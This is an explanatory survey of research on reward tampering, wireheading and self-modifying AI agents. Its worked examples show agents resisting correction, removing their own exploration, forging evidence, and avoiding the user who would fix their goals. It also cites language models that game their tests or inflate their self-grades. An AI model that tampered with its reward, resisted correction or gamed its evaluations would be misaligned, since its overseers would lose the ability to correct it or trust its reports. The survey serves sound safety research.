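|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

Agent 1 starts with A because it expects to choose A again and get 10. After the alteration it prefers B, so it ends up with −1 by the original payoffs. Agents 2 and 3 also start with A, but because they want the 10 that the altered payoffs give. By the original payoffs, the agent does best to start with B, because its later self will then choose B again, which is worth 1.

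A reader replying to Heinisch proposed a fourth agent that would choose this way. It scores the future with its current utility function but predicts that a different function will guide its later choices. It refuses the Simpleton Gambit because accepting would lead to a future that scores worse under its current function. The reader compared it to a set of agents, one for each possible utility function, playing a game against each other. Heinisch at first thought the proposal was Agent 2 in different notation. After working out the equations, Heinisch liked the new agent but thought it was no longer really AIXI. Before choosing, the agent has to calculate what its later self would do after each possible history.

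Apart from details such as the horizon, Agent 1 is the ignorant agent, Agent 2 is the hedonistic agent, and the reader's proposal is the realistic agent.

### Agents that make small mistakes

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that they maximise perfectly. An agent that overlooks a difference of 0.0045 could adopt the flawed chess policy and, by following it, later adopt a worse one. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, calculated how much an agent can lose in this way if each of its choices can be up to ε worse than the best option.

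Discounting makes the losses grow. A loss n steps ahead counts only γⁿ as much as a loss now, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε today may accept a modification that will cost ε/γⁿ when the time comes. In the worst case, the loss from step t onwards is roughly

min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) )

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 0.03 at step 10 and 1.7 at step 50. By step 67 the agent may have lost 10, the most any agent could earn in total. More farsighted agents deteriorate more slowly. With γ = 0.99 and ε again a thousandth of the maximum total, the same loss takes 689 steps.

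Wrong information is less dangerous in this respect. If the agent maximises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to ε at each step, it can lose about 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 in the example with γ = 0.9. That figure does not grow over time, because the agent never adopts a successor that scores worse on its slightly wrong utility function. Tětek and colleagues prove similar limits for an inaccurate belief and for a wrong discount factor.

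These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not conclude that every imperfect agent will do so badly. Their model lets the agent modify itself in any way at any time, and nobody outside can correct it. They suspect that other realistic models of imperfect agents would show a similar pattern, but have not proved this.

### The price of a stable goal

Designers could stop such a decline by correcting the agent, but a realistic agent has a reason to resist correction. Suppose its designers wanted it to win at chess but mistakenly gave it a utility function that counts captured pieces. Its current play scores 6 by that function. A corrected agent would sacrifice pieces to win games, and would score only 3 by the old function. The agent therefore treats the correction as a loss of 3 and would give up almost that much to prevent it. It rejects the correction for the same reason it rejects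 the command to set its utility to 1.

Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let its designers correct it. Everitt and colleagues list its absence as a problem with realistic agents, although their formal model does not include corrections by other people. A realistic agent has an incentive to resist correction once it has an action that would block it. An ignorant agent would not resist, because it expects 6 whether or not its designers change its function, but it is equally indifferent to modifications that damage it. A hedonistic agent would welcome any new function that it expected to give higher scores and resist any that it expected to give lower ones, whether or not the new function was correct.

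A realistic agent also has a reason to remove its own exploration. Designers often make an agent choose at random now and then, so that it can discover errors in its belief. Suppose it does so at one step in ten, and that it expects 0.2 from a random move and 0.6 from its best one. Its average is then 0.9 · 0.6 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.56, which gives a total of 5.6 over ten steps instead of 6. By its own estimate, the agent can gain 0.4 by deleting the part of its program that makes it explore, but that estimate comes from the belief that exploration was supposed to test.

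A realistic agent whose utility depends on its percepts may also still falsify them, even though it keeps its utility function.

A designer who is unsure what the utility function should be might let the agent learn it. If learning changes the initial function as evidence comes in, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns, because its future self would otherwise pursue something else. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, identifies this as a major difference between learning values and learning facts, since an agent's existing values affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the process. Armstrong reports a full solution for agents that assign probabilities to possible utility functions, but says this design may be too restrictive.

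## Can an agent learn its goal from a signal it can falsify?

A designer who can't write down the right utility function can let the agent learn it from evidence, such as rewards, instructions or people's behaviour. That evidence reaches the agent through sensors, so the agent may be able to alter it. A chess program that learns what counts as winning from a judge's rewards could change those rewards until they indicate that losing is good.

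### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that considers many possible utility functions and weights them by the evidence in its history. To choose an action, it looks at every history h that might follow, and scores each one with the weights it would have by then:

value of a = Σₕ P(h | a) · Σᵤ P(u | h) · u(h)

The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* illustrates this rule with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to a customer's home or workplace. Suppose the drone gives "home" a weight of 0.6 and "work" 0.4, and a delivery to the right place is worth 1. Flying straight to the home is worth 0.6. If the drone asks first and follows the answer, it always delivers to the right place, so asking is worth 1.

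This is why the rule uses the later weights. If the drone used its present ones, it would value a delivery to the home at 0.6 and a delivery to the workplace at 0.4, whatever the customer answered. Asking would then be worth 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.52, less than the 0.6 from delivering to the home without asking, so the drone would choose not to ask.

The later weights also make wireheading possible. Suppose strong wind makes half of all flights to the workplace fail. Asking honestly is then worth 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.8. The drone could instead forge a customer message saying "home". If it updates on the forgery as it would on a real message, "home" gets a weight of 1, and flying there is worth 1.

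A designer using Dewey's formula could avoid this mistake. The history includes the drone's own actions, so the designer could specify that a forged message is no evidence at all. "Home" would then keep its weight of 0.6, and forging the message would be worth only 0.6. But the designer would have to foresee every way the drone could corrupt its evidence.

### Value reinforcement learning

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* tries to remove the incentive without such a list. The agent learns its utility function from rewards. As before, it receives r = dₛ(u*(s)), the intended reward u*(s) after any distortion dₛ. The paper calls u*(s) the inner reward and dₛ the delusion function.

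The agent has two beliefs about rewards. The first, B, is its ordinary belief about the world. As before, B(s | a) is the probability of the next state given the action, and B(r | s) is the probability of the observed reward given the state. If the agent has fixed its sensor at 1, B assigns that reading a probability of 1.

The other belief, C, is about utility functions. C(u) is the weight of the function u before the reward arrives. The agent then discards every function that would have given the state a different score and rescales the rest:

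C(u | s, r) = C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)

C(r | s, u) is 1 if u(s) = r and 0 otherwise, and C(r | s) is the total weight of the functions that give s the score r. This update treats every reading as accurate, including one from a sensor that the agent has tampered with.

An agent without further restrictions maximises

V(a) = Σₛ,ᵣ,ᵤ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

The formula scores states rather than rewards, but it gives the same result as ordinary reinforcement learning. After the update, every remaining function gives s the score r, so the average of u(s) is r. The agent therefore maximises expected reward and will falsify the reward if it can.

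Everitt and Hutter add a rule. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s to which the action might lead. In other words, the agent's prediction of what it will observe must match what its candidate utility functions predict. Fixing the sensor at 1 usually breaks the rule, because the agent is then certain of seeing 1 while many of the candidates predict something else. The agent can check this by querying its own beliefs, even if nobody can read from its internal representation whether a sensor is broken.

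### Why the rule removes the incentive

Take an allowed action and a state s to which it might lead. On average over the rewards the agent expects to see, the later weight of a utility function u is

Σᵣ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = Σᵣ B(r | s) · C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)

The rule makes B(r | s) and C(r | s) equal, so they cancel. What remains is C(u) · Σᵣ C(r | s, u), and the sum is 1 because u gives the state exactly one score. The average later weight is therefore C(u), the weight that u had before. Substituting this into the value formula gives

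V(a) = Σₛ,ᵤ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The reward no longer appears. Among the allowed actions, the agent gains nothing by changing its evidence, just like an agent with a fixed utility function over states.

The agent can still learn. Opening a fridge shouldn't by itself change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Someone who opens the door while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes breaks this principle, because they are certain in advance to conclude that there is milk. Everitt and Hutter adapted the principle from Armstrong, who called it conservation of expected ethics.

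### A chess agent that could decide to lose

In the paper's example, a chess agent can reach two positions, a neutral one and one in which it has lost. It considers two utility functions:

| Utility function | Weight | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁, the true one | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can also change its reward sensor. Suppose it loses on purpose and sets the sensor to always read 1. This reading contradicts u₁, so all the weight moves to u₂, which gives the lost position a score of 1. The unrestricted agent values this plan at 1. It values going to the neutral position at 0, because both functions score that position 0. It therefore prefers to lose and manipulate the evidence to favour the less likely utility function.

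The rule forbids this plan. B gives the reading 1 a probability of 1 after the sensor has been fixed, but C gives it only 1/3, the weight of u₂. The restricted agent can still lose with an honest sensor, which is worth

2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3

It compares this with 0 and chooses the neutral position.

The rule allows some delusions. In the neutral position, a sensor stuck at 0 passes because both utility functions predict 0. The paper also describes this delusion as allowed in the lost position, along with one that swaps 1 and −1. But by the paper's definition, neither delusion passes in the lost position. A stuck sensor shows a 0 that neither function predicts, and the swap gives the reading 1 a probability of 2/3 instead of 1/3. The agent makes the same choice whether or not these two delusions are allowed.

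Everitt and Hutter also tested the rule in a simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions. The sensor could be accurate, reverse the sign of the reward, always show −3 or always show 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, and there were ten candidate utility functions. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state in which the sensor showed 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with an accurate sensor.

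The experimenters got the weights C(u) by giving the agent two states in which they knew the sensor was accurate. In each state, the probability B gives to a reward must equal the total weight of the functions that predict it. This gives linear equations for the weights, and two well-chosen states were enough to solve them. The agent could move to any state, so the experiment confirms that the calculation works but does not test whether a learner could find states with an accurate sensor itself.

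### What the theorem assumes

The agent in the theorem takes one action and receives one reward, so it never uses what it learns and has no chance to remove the rule. This matters because the rule limits the agent's options without changing its values. The agent's value formula still assigns 1 to losing with a fixed sensor. An agent with more steps might gain by building a second machine that does not follow the rule, a case the theorem does not cover.

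Everitt and Hutter reject dropping the rule and having the agent maximise the final formula directly, updating the weights after each reward. They argue that the agent's goal would then change at every step, so, like a realistic agent, it would want to stop itself from learning.

The theorem also requires B and C to agree wherever the sensor is accurate. If they don't, the rule may forbid actions that keep the sensor accurate, and may leave no action allowed. Everitt and Hutter leave open how much B and C can disagree before the result fails. The rule also doesn't help if one of the candidate utility functions assigns utility directly to a high reading. Such a function fits every reward the agent could observe, so no evidence counts against it.

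Finally, Everitt and Hutter assume that the signal is honest unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. They consider this natural because accidental self-delusion is unlikely. But a software bug or another person can also falsify a reward. The agent would then learn the wrong utility function even with no incentive to do so.

### Rewards that may already be corrupt

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) drops this last assumption. In its model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, the world has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. Each state has an intended reward between 0 and 1, which a corruption function turns into the observed reward. The agent knows neither the intended reward function nor the corruption function.

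The model covers false rewards from any cause, so it includes reward gaming as well as tampering. Examples include a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading, and the circling boat in CoastRunners.

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its regret, which is the total intended reward it misses compared with an agent that knows the environment. They take the worst case over all the environments the agent might face. If every intended reward function and every corruption function is possible, then for any policy π

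regret(π) ≥ ½ · the largest regret any policy can have

The proof pairs every environment with another in which each intended reward x becomes 1 − x and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. An agent can't distinguish the two environments, so it behaves identically in both. If its intended rewards over t steps total G in one, they total t − G in the other.

Suppose that over ten steps the best policy earns 10 and the worst earns 0. An agent that earns 7 has a regret of 3, but in the mirror image it earns 3 and has a regret of 7. The two regrets always add up to 10, so the larger one is at least 5, half the maximum. The robot in the shower faces the same problem. The shower reward may be false, in which case the robot should bake cakes instead, or the cake reward may be false and the shower reward real. The robot cannot find out which is true by gathering more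 experience with the same signal.

Assumptions about the corruption can break this symmetry. Everitt and colleagues assume that the designer has made some states safe, and that at most q of the other, risky states give corrupt rewards. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can reach any state and stay there, and many states have high rewards. Even so, an ordinary reinforcement learner can do almost as badly as possible, and so can an agent that uses observed rewards only as evidence about the intended ones.

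An agent explores ten risky states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, then settles in the one that shows 1. But that state might really be worth 0.1, and the one that shows 0.1 might be worth 1. The agent would then lose 0.9 at every step, though only two states are corrupt. This is a worst case, and an agent that rightly considers such a world improbable can still do well on average. But even an agent with no interest in falsifying its evidence can end up in the same corrupt state as one that wants a high reading.

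*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) instead assumes that each reward the learner observes is arbitrary with a fixed probability ε and otherwise comes from the true source. It also allows false reports of the next state, which Everitt and colleagues left for later work. If ε is small, most of the rewards observed over repeated visits to the same state come from the true source. This model fits a faulty connection better than the robot in the shower, which gets a false reading every time it stands there.

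An agent can also protect itself by optimising less. A quantilising agent, an idea from Jessica Taylor, picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays there. If q of n states are corrupt and the environment is easy, a suitable threshold limits the average regret per step to

1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

This is about 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt. The method depends on good states greatly outnumbering corrupt ones. Everitt and colleagues tested it on a grid of 25 tiles, one of which showed a reward of 1 but had an intended reward of 0. With four goal tiles, each worth 0.9, quantilising agents earned an average intended reward of 0.67 to 0.77 per step, depending on the threshold, while a Q-learning agent earned 0.01. With only one goal tile, the quantilising agents earned 0.05 to 0.38.

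### Feedback about other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the shower corrupts the robot's sensor so that it registers a high reward, nothing the robot observes elsewhere can contradict that reading. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which the agent can receive information about the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could be in the kitchen and ask somebody there whether it should stand in the shower.

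Suppose there are only two rooms, rewards are 0 or 1, and at most one room corrupts what the robot observes there. In the kitchen, the robot observes that the kitchen's reward is 0, and in the shower, it observes that the shower's reward is 1. Either observation could be false, so the intended rewards of the kitchen and shower could be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1. Now suppose the robot receives feedback on both rooms in each room, and both times it observes 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower. These must be the intended rewards, because both rooms would have to be corrupt for either value to be wrong.

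In general, the agent can learn every intended reward in finite expected time if, for each state, at least one of these conditions holds:

- The agent can get feedback about the state from a safe state.
- It can get such feedback from more than 2q states.

If at most three sources are false (q = 3), seven sources are enough, because the other four agree. The average regret of an agent that uses this information well approaches zero.

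Everitt and colleagues apply the conditions to several ways of teaching values. A supervisor in the laboratory can evaluate any situation, and stories can describe any situation from almost anywhere, so both could meet the conditions. Watching people's actions is less reliable, because it mainly informs the agent about situations close to the present one. If the agent misperceives those actions in one place, it may conclude that people want it to stay there.

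The guarantee assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on the state the feedback is about. A broken sensor can satisfy this assumption, but a supervisor who wrongly believes that showers are good for robots violates it, because the robot would hear the same mistake in every room. The set of corrupt states also has to stay fixed. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent can spread the corruption, for instance by building a delusion box that it carries everywhere.

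### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applied decoupling to actions. The agent learns from approval, a score that a supervisor gives to an action after considering its long-term consequences. Because the supervisor has already considered them, the agent only has to maximise its next score.

This short-sightedness removes part of the incentive. Suppose the cleaning robot's reward comes from a ceiling camera, and that it needs one step to fetch a ladder before it can cover the lens. With γ = 0.9, fetching the ladder and then collecting a reward of 1 at every step is worth 0.9 · 10 = 9, while cleaning is worth 8. An ordinary reinforcement learner therefore fetches the ladder, but a robot that maximises only its next approval score does so only if the supervisor approves of fetching ladders. If that robot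 is already on a ladder next to the camera, however, it still gains by covering the lens.

Decoupling deals with this remaining case. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks for feedback on the other, then learns only from that feedback.

Suppose a robot can clean, which has an approval of 1, or press a button, which has an approval of 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives at that step. If the robot asks about the action it takes, it observes 1 for cleaning and 10 for pressing. If it instead draws the action it takes and the action it asks about independently, and presses the button half the time, feedback on cleaning is either 1 or 11, averaging 6, and feedback on pressing is either 0 or 10, averaging 5. Cleaning averages 1 more, which is the true difference in approval, so the robot learns to clean.

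Uesato and colleagues prove this for policy gradient methods, which adjust the parameters of a policy so as to make well-scored actions more likely. Let A(s, k) be the approval of the query action k, and let c be the amount that tampering adds. The average adjustment is proportional to

E[(A(s, k) + c) · ∇log π(k | s)] = E[A(s, k) · ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k | s)]

The gradient ∇log π(k | s) is the direction that makes k more likely. The equation holds because c depends on the action taken, which the agent draws independently of k. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1, so increases in some are offset by decreases in others. Tampering therefore does not change the average adjustment.

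They tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world in which the agent can physically disturb the blocks that store its feedback. The task was to collect apples, including a large one behind a locked door. The table shows how often each agent tampered and its average true return.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
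| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Trained on rewards that nobody could falsify | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from tampering, so its 6 per cent was presumably accidental. Most of the improvement came from approval and short-sightedness, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The penalty failed even though the detector had recognised every case of tampering by an earlier agent. The new agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

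The approval scores in these tests came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the supervisor was much more reliable than a person would be. The proof also requires that tampering change the feedback on all actions by the same amount, an assumption Uesato and colleagues think is too strong for many real settings. Suppose the button adds 10 only when the robot asks about pressing the button. If the robot presses it with probability p, the average feedback on pressing is 10 · p, while feedback on cleaning is always 1. The robot learns to press the button if p is above 0.1. Below that it still learns to clean, which fits their suspicion that the method can tolerate such tampering if it is rare.

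### Successors from 2025 and 2026

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applied approval and short-sightedness to language models. An overseer scores each step by how useful it seems for the future, without waiting to see its results. In one test, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

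MONA removes the incentive to prepare for tampering at a later step. It does not include Uesato and colleagues' separate query action, so an agent can still gain from a single action that misleads the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues also found that tampering over several steps can return if approval depends on observed outcomes. In addition, the agent will not learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues therefore didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they considered to have limited potential for harm.

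A language model whose reward is the grade it gives its own work can falsify that reward by writing down a high number. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* compared two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, trained with and without this kind of reward. When Llama was trained with it to summarise news articles, its reward rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. When it was trained on an external score instead, its accuracy was about 0.20.

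In a third version, the models graded themselves but the grades did not affect the reward. On summaries, their grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grades were the reward. Separating the grades from the reward removed the error that the incentive caused, but the remaining overconfidence would still mislead anyone who relied on the grades.

Decoupled feedback also helps only if the agent draws the right conclusions from it. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tested this with a game based on the mirror-image argument. Exactly one of two options earns a point, and a source reports the result of each round. If the reports reverse after the fourth round, either the options have swapped values or the source has started to report the opposite of every result. The prompt then gives the true result of one later round. Because a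 source that starts reporting the opposite never stops, that result shows which explanation is correct.

The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, recognised a lying source every time. But it called an honest source a liar in 38 per cent of cases in which nothing had changed, although it made no such mistakes when the prompt stated the answer. Its accuracy with honest sources also fell by about 33 percentage points when the verified result came from the sixth round instead of the fifth, although this difference does not affect the correct answer. These models date from 2024 and had to reply with a single letter, so newer models that reason in writing may do better.

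Nik Khah also asked the models which of two new options gave a reward, based on the source's reports about them. When the two Qwen models had correctly identified the source as lying, they should have chosen the opposite of what it reported, but they followed its report more than 80 per cent of the time.

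## Which causal links must be cut to remove the incentive?

Several designs so far make the agent's score independent of something the agent could alter. For example, the value formula of a utility agent contains no reward, and decoupled approval scores an action that the agent samples independently of the one it takes. A causal influence diagram shows such dependencies as arrows, so a designer can look for an unwanted one before building the agent. Everitt and colleagues, in their paper on reward tampering, use these diagrams to express many known remedies in one notation and identify what each assumes.

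### Reading a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram has squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the utilities it maximises, and circles, or chance nodes, for everything else that can vary. A solid arrow means that one variable may causally affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision is an information link, which shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop. The modeller specifies the probabilities for each chance node and utility, given the nodes with arrows into it. The agent then chooses the decision rules that give the highest expected sum of utilities.

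In ordinary reinforcement learning, solid arrows run from each state and action to the next state, and from each state to its reward. A dotted arrow runs from each state to the agent's action in it. The first action can affect the second reward only along the path

a₁ → s₂ → r₂

An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. It can have such a goal for a variable X only if a path that follows the arrows leads from a decision through X to a utility:

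decision → … → X → … → utility

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved that this test is correct for diagrams with a single decision. They suppose that the agent could choose its influence on X separately from its influence on everything else, and ask whether that choice would change its expected utility. If no path runs from the decision through X to the utility, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the utility, so the choice makes no difference, whatever the probabilities are.

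In any diagram with such a path, some probabilities produce the incentive, but others may not. If a reward function already gives the maximum in every state, for example, the agent gains nothing by altering it, even though the path exists. A diagram can therefore rule an incentive out, but it cannot prove that one exists or show how strong it is. Those conclusions require assumptions about the size of the rewards. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) assumes that some action fixes every future reward above any legitimate reward, which implies that the best policy tampers.

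*Agent Incentives* applies the test to a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change the opinions. The designer can instead base the reward on the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The posts still influence the user's opinions, but those opinions no longer influence the reward. The test covers only what an agent could gain from, so the system may still change the opinions as a side effect.

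*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention from incentive. An agent's intention concerns its reasons for choosing its policy, whereas an incentive concerns what the best policies could gain from controlling a variable. The paper shows that the same graphical criteria apply to both.

If a variable affects the utilities only through the agent's own later actions, the agent can benefit from influencing it only by making it more informative. For example, a map of the dirt in a room affects the floor only through where the robot decides to clean.

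### The path through the reward function

In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the agent should collect diamonds, but the two reward parameters start with the wrong signs. The agent can flip the signs itself or pass the user, who corrects them.

In a diagram with a fixed reward function, the parameters are a single node θ. It has arrows to all the rewards, but no arrow leads into it from an action. The agent can raise its reward only by changing the state, as the designer wants. If the reward function can change, each step has its own node θₜ, with arrows into it from the previous action, state and parameters. This creates a new path:

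a₁ → θ₂ → r₂

In the gridworld, the agent uses this path when it stands on a parameter tile or walks around the user.

Suppose there is one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. The table shows the reward per step for each outcome.

| In the goal area | Initial parameters (rock +1, diamond −1) | Corrected parameters (rock −1, diamond +1) | Both parameters at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
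| the diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| both rocks | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| all three | 1 | −1 | 3 |

An ordinary reinforcement learner compares all the entries, because it can influence which column applies. It sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything for a reward of 3.

A designer can cut the new path in two places. Locks and encryption are meant to cut the link a₁ → θ₂ by keeping the agent away from the parameters. Everitt and colleagues do not expect such defences to hold against a sufficiently capable agent. Most of the designs they analyse instead cut the link θ₂ → r₂, so the agent gains nothing directly from changing the parameters even if it can.

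### Scoring the future with the current reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a design for his Gödel machine. At step k, the agent predicts future states and scores all of them with the reward function it has at that moment. It replaces

Σₜ R(sₜ; θₜ) with Σₜ R(sₜ; θₖ)

Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. In the diagram for the first decision, an arrow θ₁ → r₂ replaces the arrow θ₂ → r₂. The agent cannot influence θ₁, because it is already fixed when the agent acts. Setting both parameters to +1 and collecting everything is now worth only 1 under the initial parameters, so the agent no longer gains by inflating them.

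However, the agent will use θ₂ to choose its next action, and it may or may not plan for this. If it does, another path remains:

a₁ → θ₂ → a₂ → s₃ → r₃

Here θ₁ determines r₃, but θ₂ determines the actions that lead to it. In the gridworld, if the parameters stay unchanged, the agent collects two rocks for a reward of 2. If the user corrects the parameters, the agent will later collect the diamond instead, which is worth −1 by the initial parameters. The agent therefore avoids both the user and the tiles, and collects rocks. This is the realistic agent again, which has an incentive to preserve its utility function.

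Everitt and colleagues show that preservation is this agent's only incentive regarding the reward function, provided that three further arrows are missing:

- The reward function is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can inspect it, because the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- It carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter it just to learn something from the user's reaction.
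- The score depends only on the state, not on which reward function the agent will have by then.

If the agent does not plan for the change, it chooses a₁ as though its current reward function would also govern a₂. This removes the link from θ₂ to a₂, and with it the last path through θ₂, from the diagram of what the agent maximises. The agent then has no incentive to change or protect the reward function. This result needs only the first and last of the three assumptions, because the agent also ignores anything it might learn from a later reward function.

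In the gridworld, this agent sets out to collect rocks, passes the user on the way, and collects the diamond once the user has corrected the parameters. But it does not seek out the user, so if the user stood away from its route, it would collect the two rocks, for an intended reward of −2. It would also walk across a parameter tile that lay on its shortest route. Which version is preferable depends on whether it is more important for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or for the user to be able to change it.

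Some learning algorithms behave like one version or the other without special design. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents that sometimes carry out a different action from the one their policy selects, for instance because a supervisor intervenes. Q-learning values a state as if the agent will take its best action there, so it converges on the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened.

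Suppose a corridor leads to a reward of 1 after two steps, a detour leads to the same reward after four, and a supervisor stops the robot in the corridor half the time. With γ = 0.9, the corridor is worth 0.81 without the supervisor and 0.405 with one, while the detour is worth 0.66. Q-learning settles on the corridor, but an evolution strategy, which tries whole policies and favours those with the highest total reward, learns to take the detour.

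Sarsa is an algorithm that estimates the value of its own current policy. If its update uses the next action that the policy selects, Sarsa ignores interventions, as Q-learning does. If the update instead uses the action that the agent carries out, Sarsa may learn to steer towards states where nobody intervenes. Like the ignorant agent, a learner that ignores interventions does not learn to avoid damaging itself.

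### Learning a reward function the agent cannot steer

Neither version both plans for corrections and welcomes them. An agent can do both if it treats corrections as evidence about a reward function it cannot influence.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, compared two ways of learning from people. In reward modelling, a model trained on people's feedback computes the reward, which creates the path

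action → feedback → reward

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the reward depends directly on a person's preferences, which the agent never observes. The arrow from feedback to reward is missing, and feedback matters only because the agent can use it to choose better actions later:

action → feedback → later action → state → reward

The reward tampering paper calls this approach direct learning. Under the rule about information, the agent's only remaining incentive is to make the feedback more informative. In the gridworld, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects the diamond. The same incentive could also lead an agent to interrogate its user by force.

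The result requires that feedback affect the world only through the agent's actions. But in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the feedback is the person's own actions, which also change the world directly. An agent might therefore influence those actions for the help they provide as well as for the information. The result also requires that the state carry no information about the intended reward function, but a home, for example, usually reflects its owner's preferences.

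The designer also has to specify how likely each piece of feedback is under each possible reward function, which is difficult in practice. The agent cannot learn this from experience, because it never observes the intended reward. Suppose the agent considers diamonds and rocks equally likely to be the goal, and the user says "diamonds". If the designer specified that users are right nine times in ten, the probability of diamonds rises to 0.9. If the designer specified only half the time, it stays at 0.5, and the agent ignores a correct instruction. A common assumption is that people act roughly rationally in pursuit of their goals, but this may not hold for feedback that the agent has tampered with.

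Another design avoids this specification by having the agent maximise the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues illustrate the idea with an envelope in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). An agent that has to follow whatever instructions are in the envelope in an hour can write them itself. But if it has to follow the instructions somebody would have put there if the agent had never been switched on, it learns nothing about them by writing its own.

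The diagram contains a real copy of the world, with the agent's actual actions, and a hypothetical copy in which the agent follows the safe policy. The rewards depend on the real states and the hypothetical reward function, so no arrow leads from a change in the real reward function to a reward. In the gridworld, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the parameters, so it collects the diamond. The agent still has an incentive to make the real reward function more informative about the hypothetical one.

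This design depends on the agent predicting how the user would have behaved. It can learn to do this only if the user responds to events the same way in both copies. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the hypothetical copy, for example because something happened only in the real copy.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid where an agent learns from a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. A banker gets a reward of 10 for reaching the money, and a doctor gets 1 for reaching the stethoscope. Each step subtracts 0.1. An ordinary learner adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, and stays undecided if it asks neither. The counterfactual learner uses the answer the mother would give if it went straight to her, which the experimenters treated as correct.

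| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner's own estimate | Its reward by the correct standard | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| any combination, equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the top row, the ordinary learner walks to the mother for an answer it can already predict, because its reward function changes only once she answers. In the middle row, it avoids asking because the answer would commit it to the less rewarding career, and it takes the money while still nominally undecided. In the bottom row, it asks the father because he is closer.

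The experiment also shows the difference between two properties of a learning process. The process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's observations reveal. It is unriggable if the agent cannot change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. An unriggable process can still give the agent an incentive to manipulate it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns the reward if its opponent wins. Each function still has a probability of ½, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

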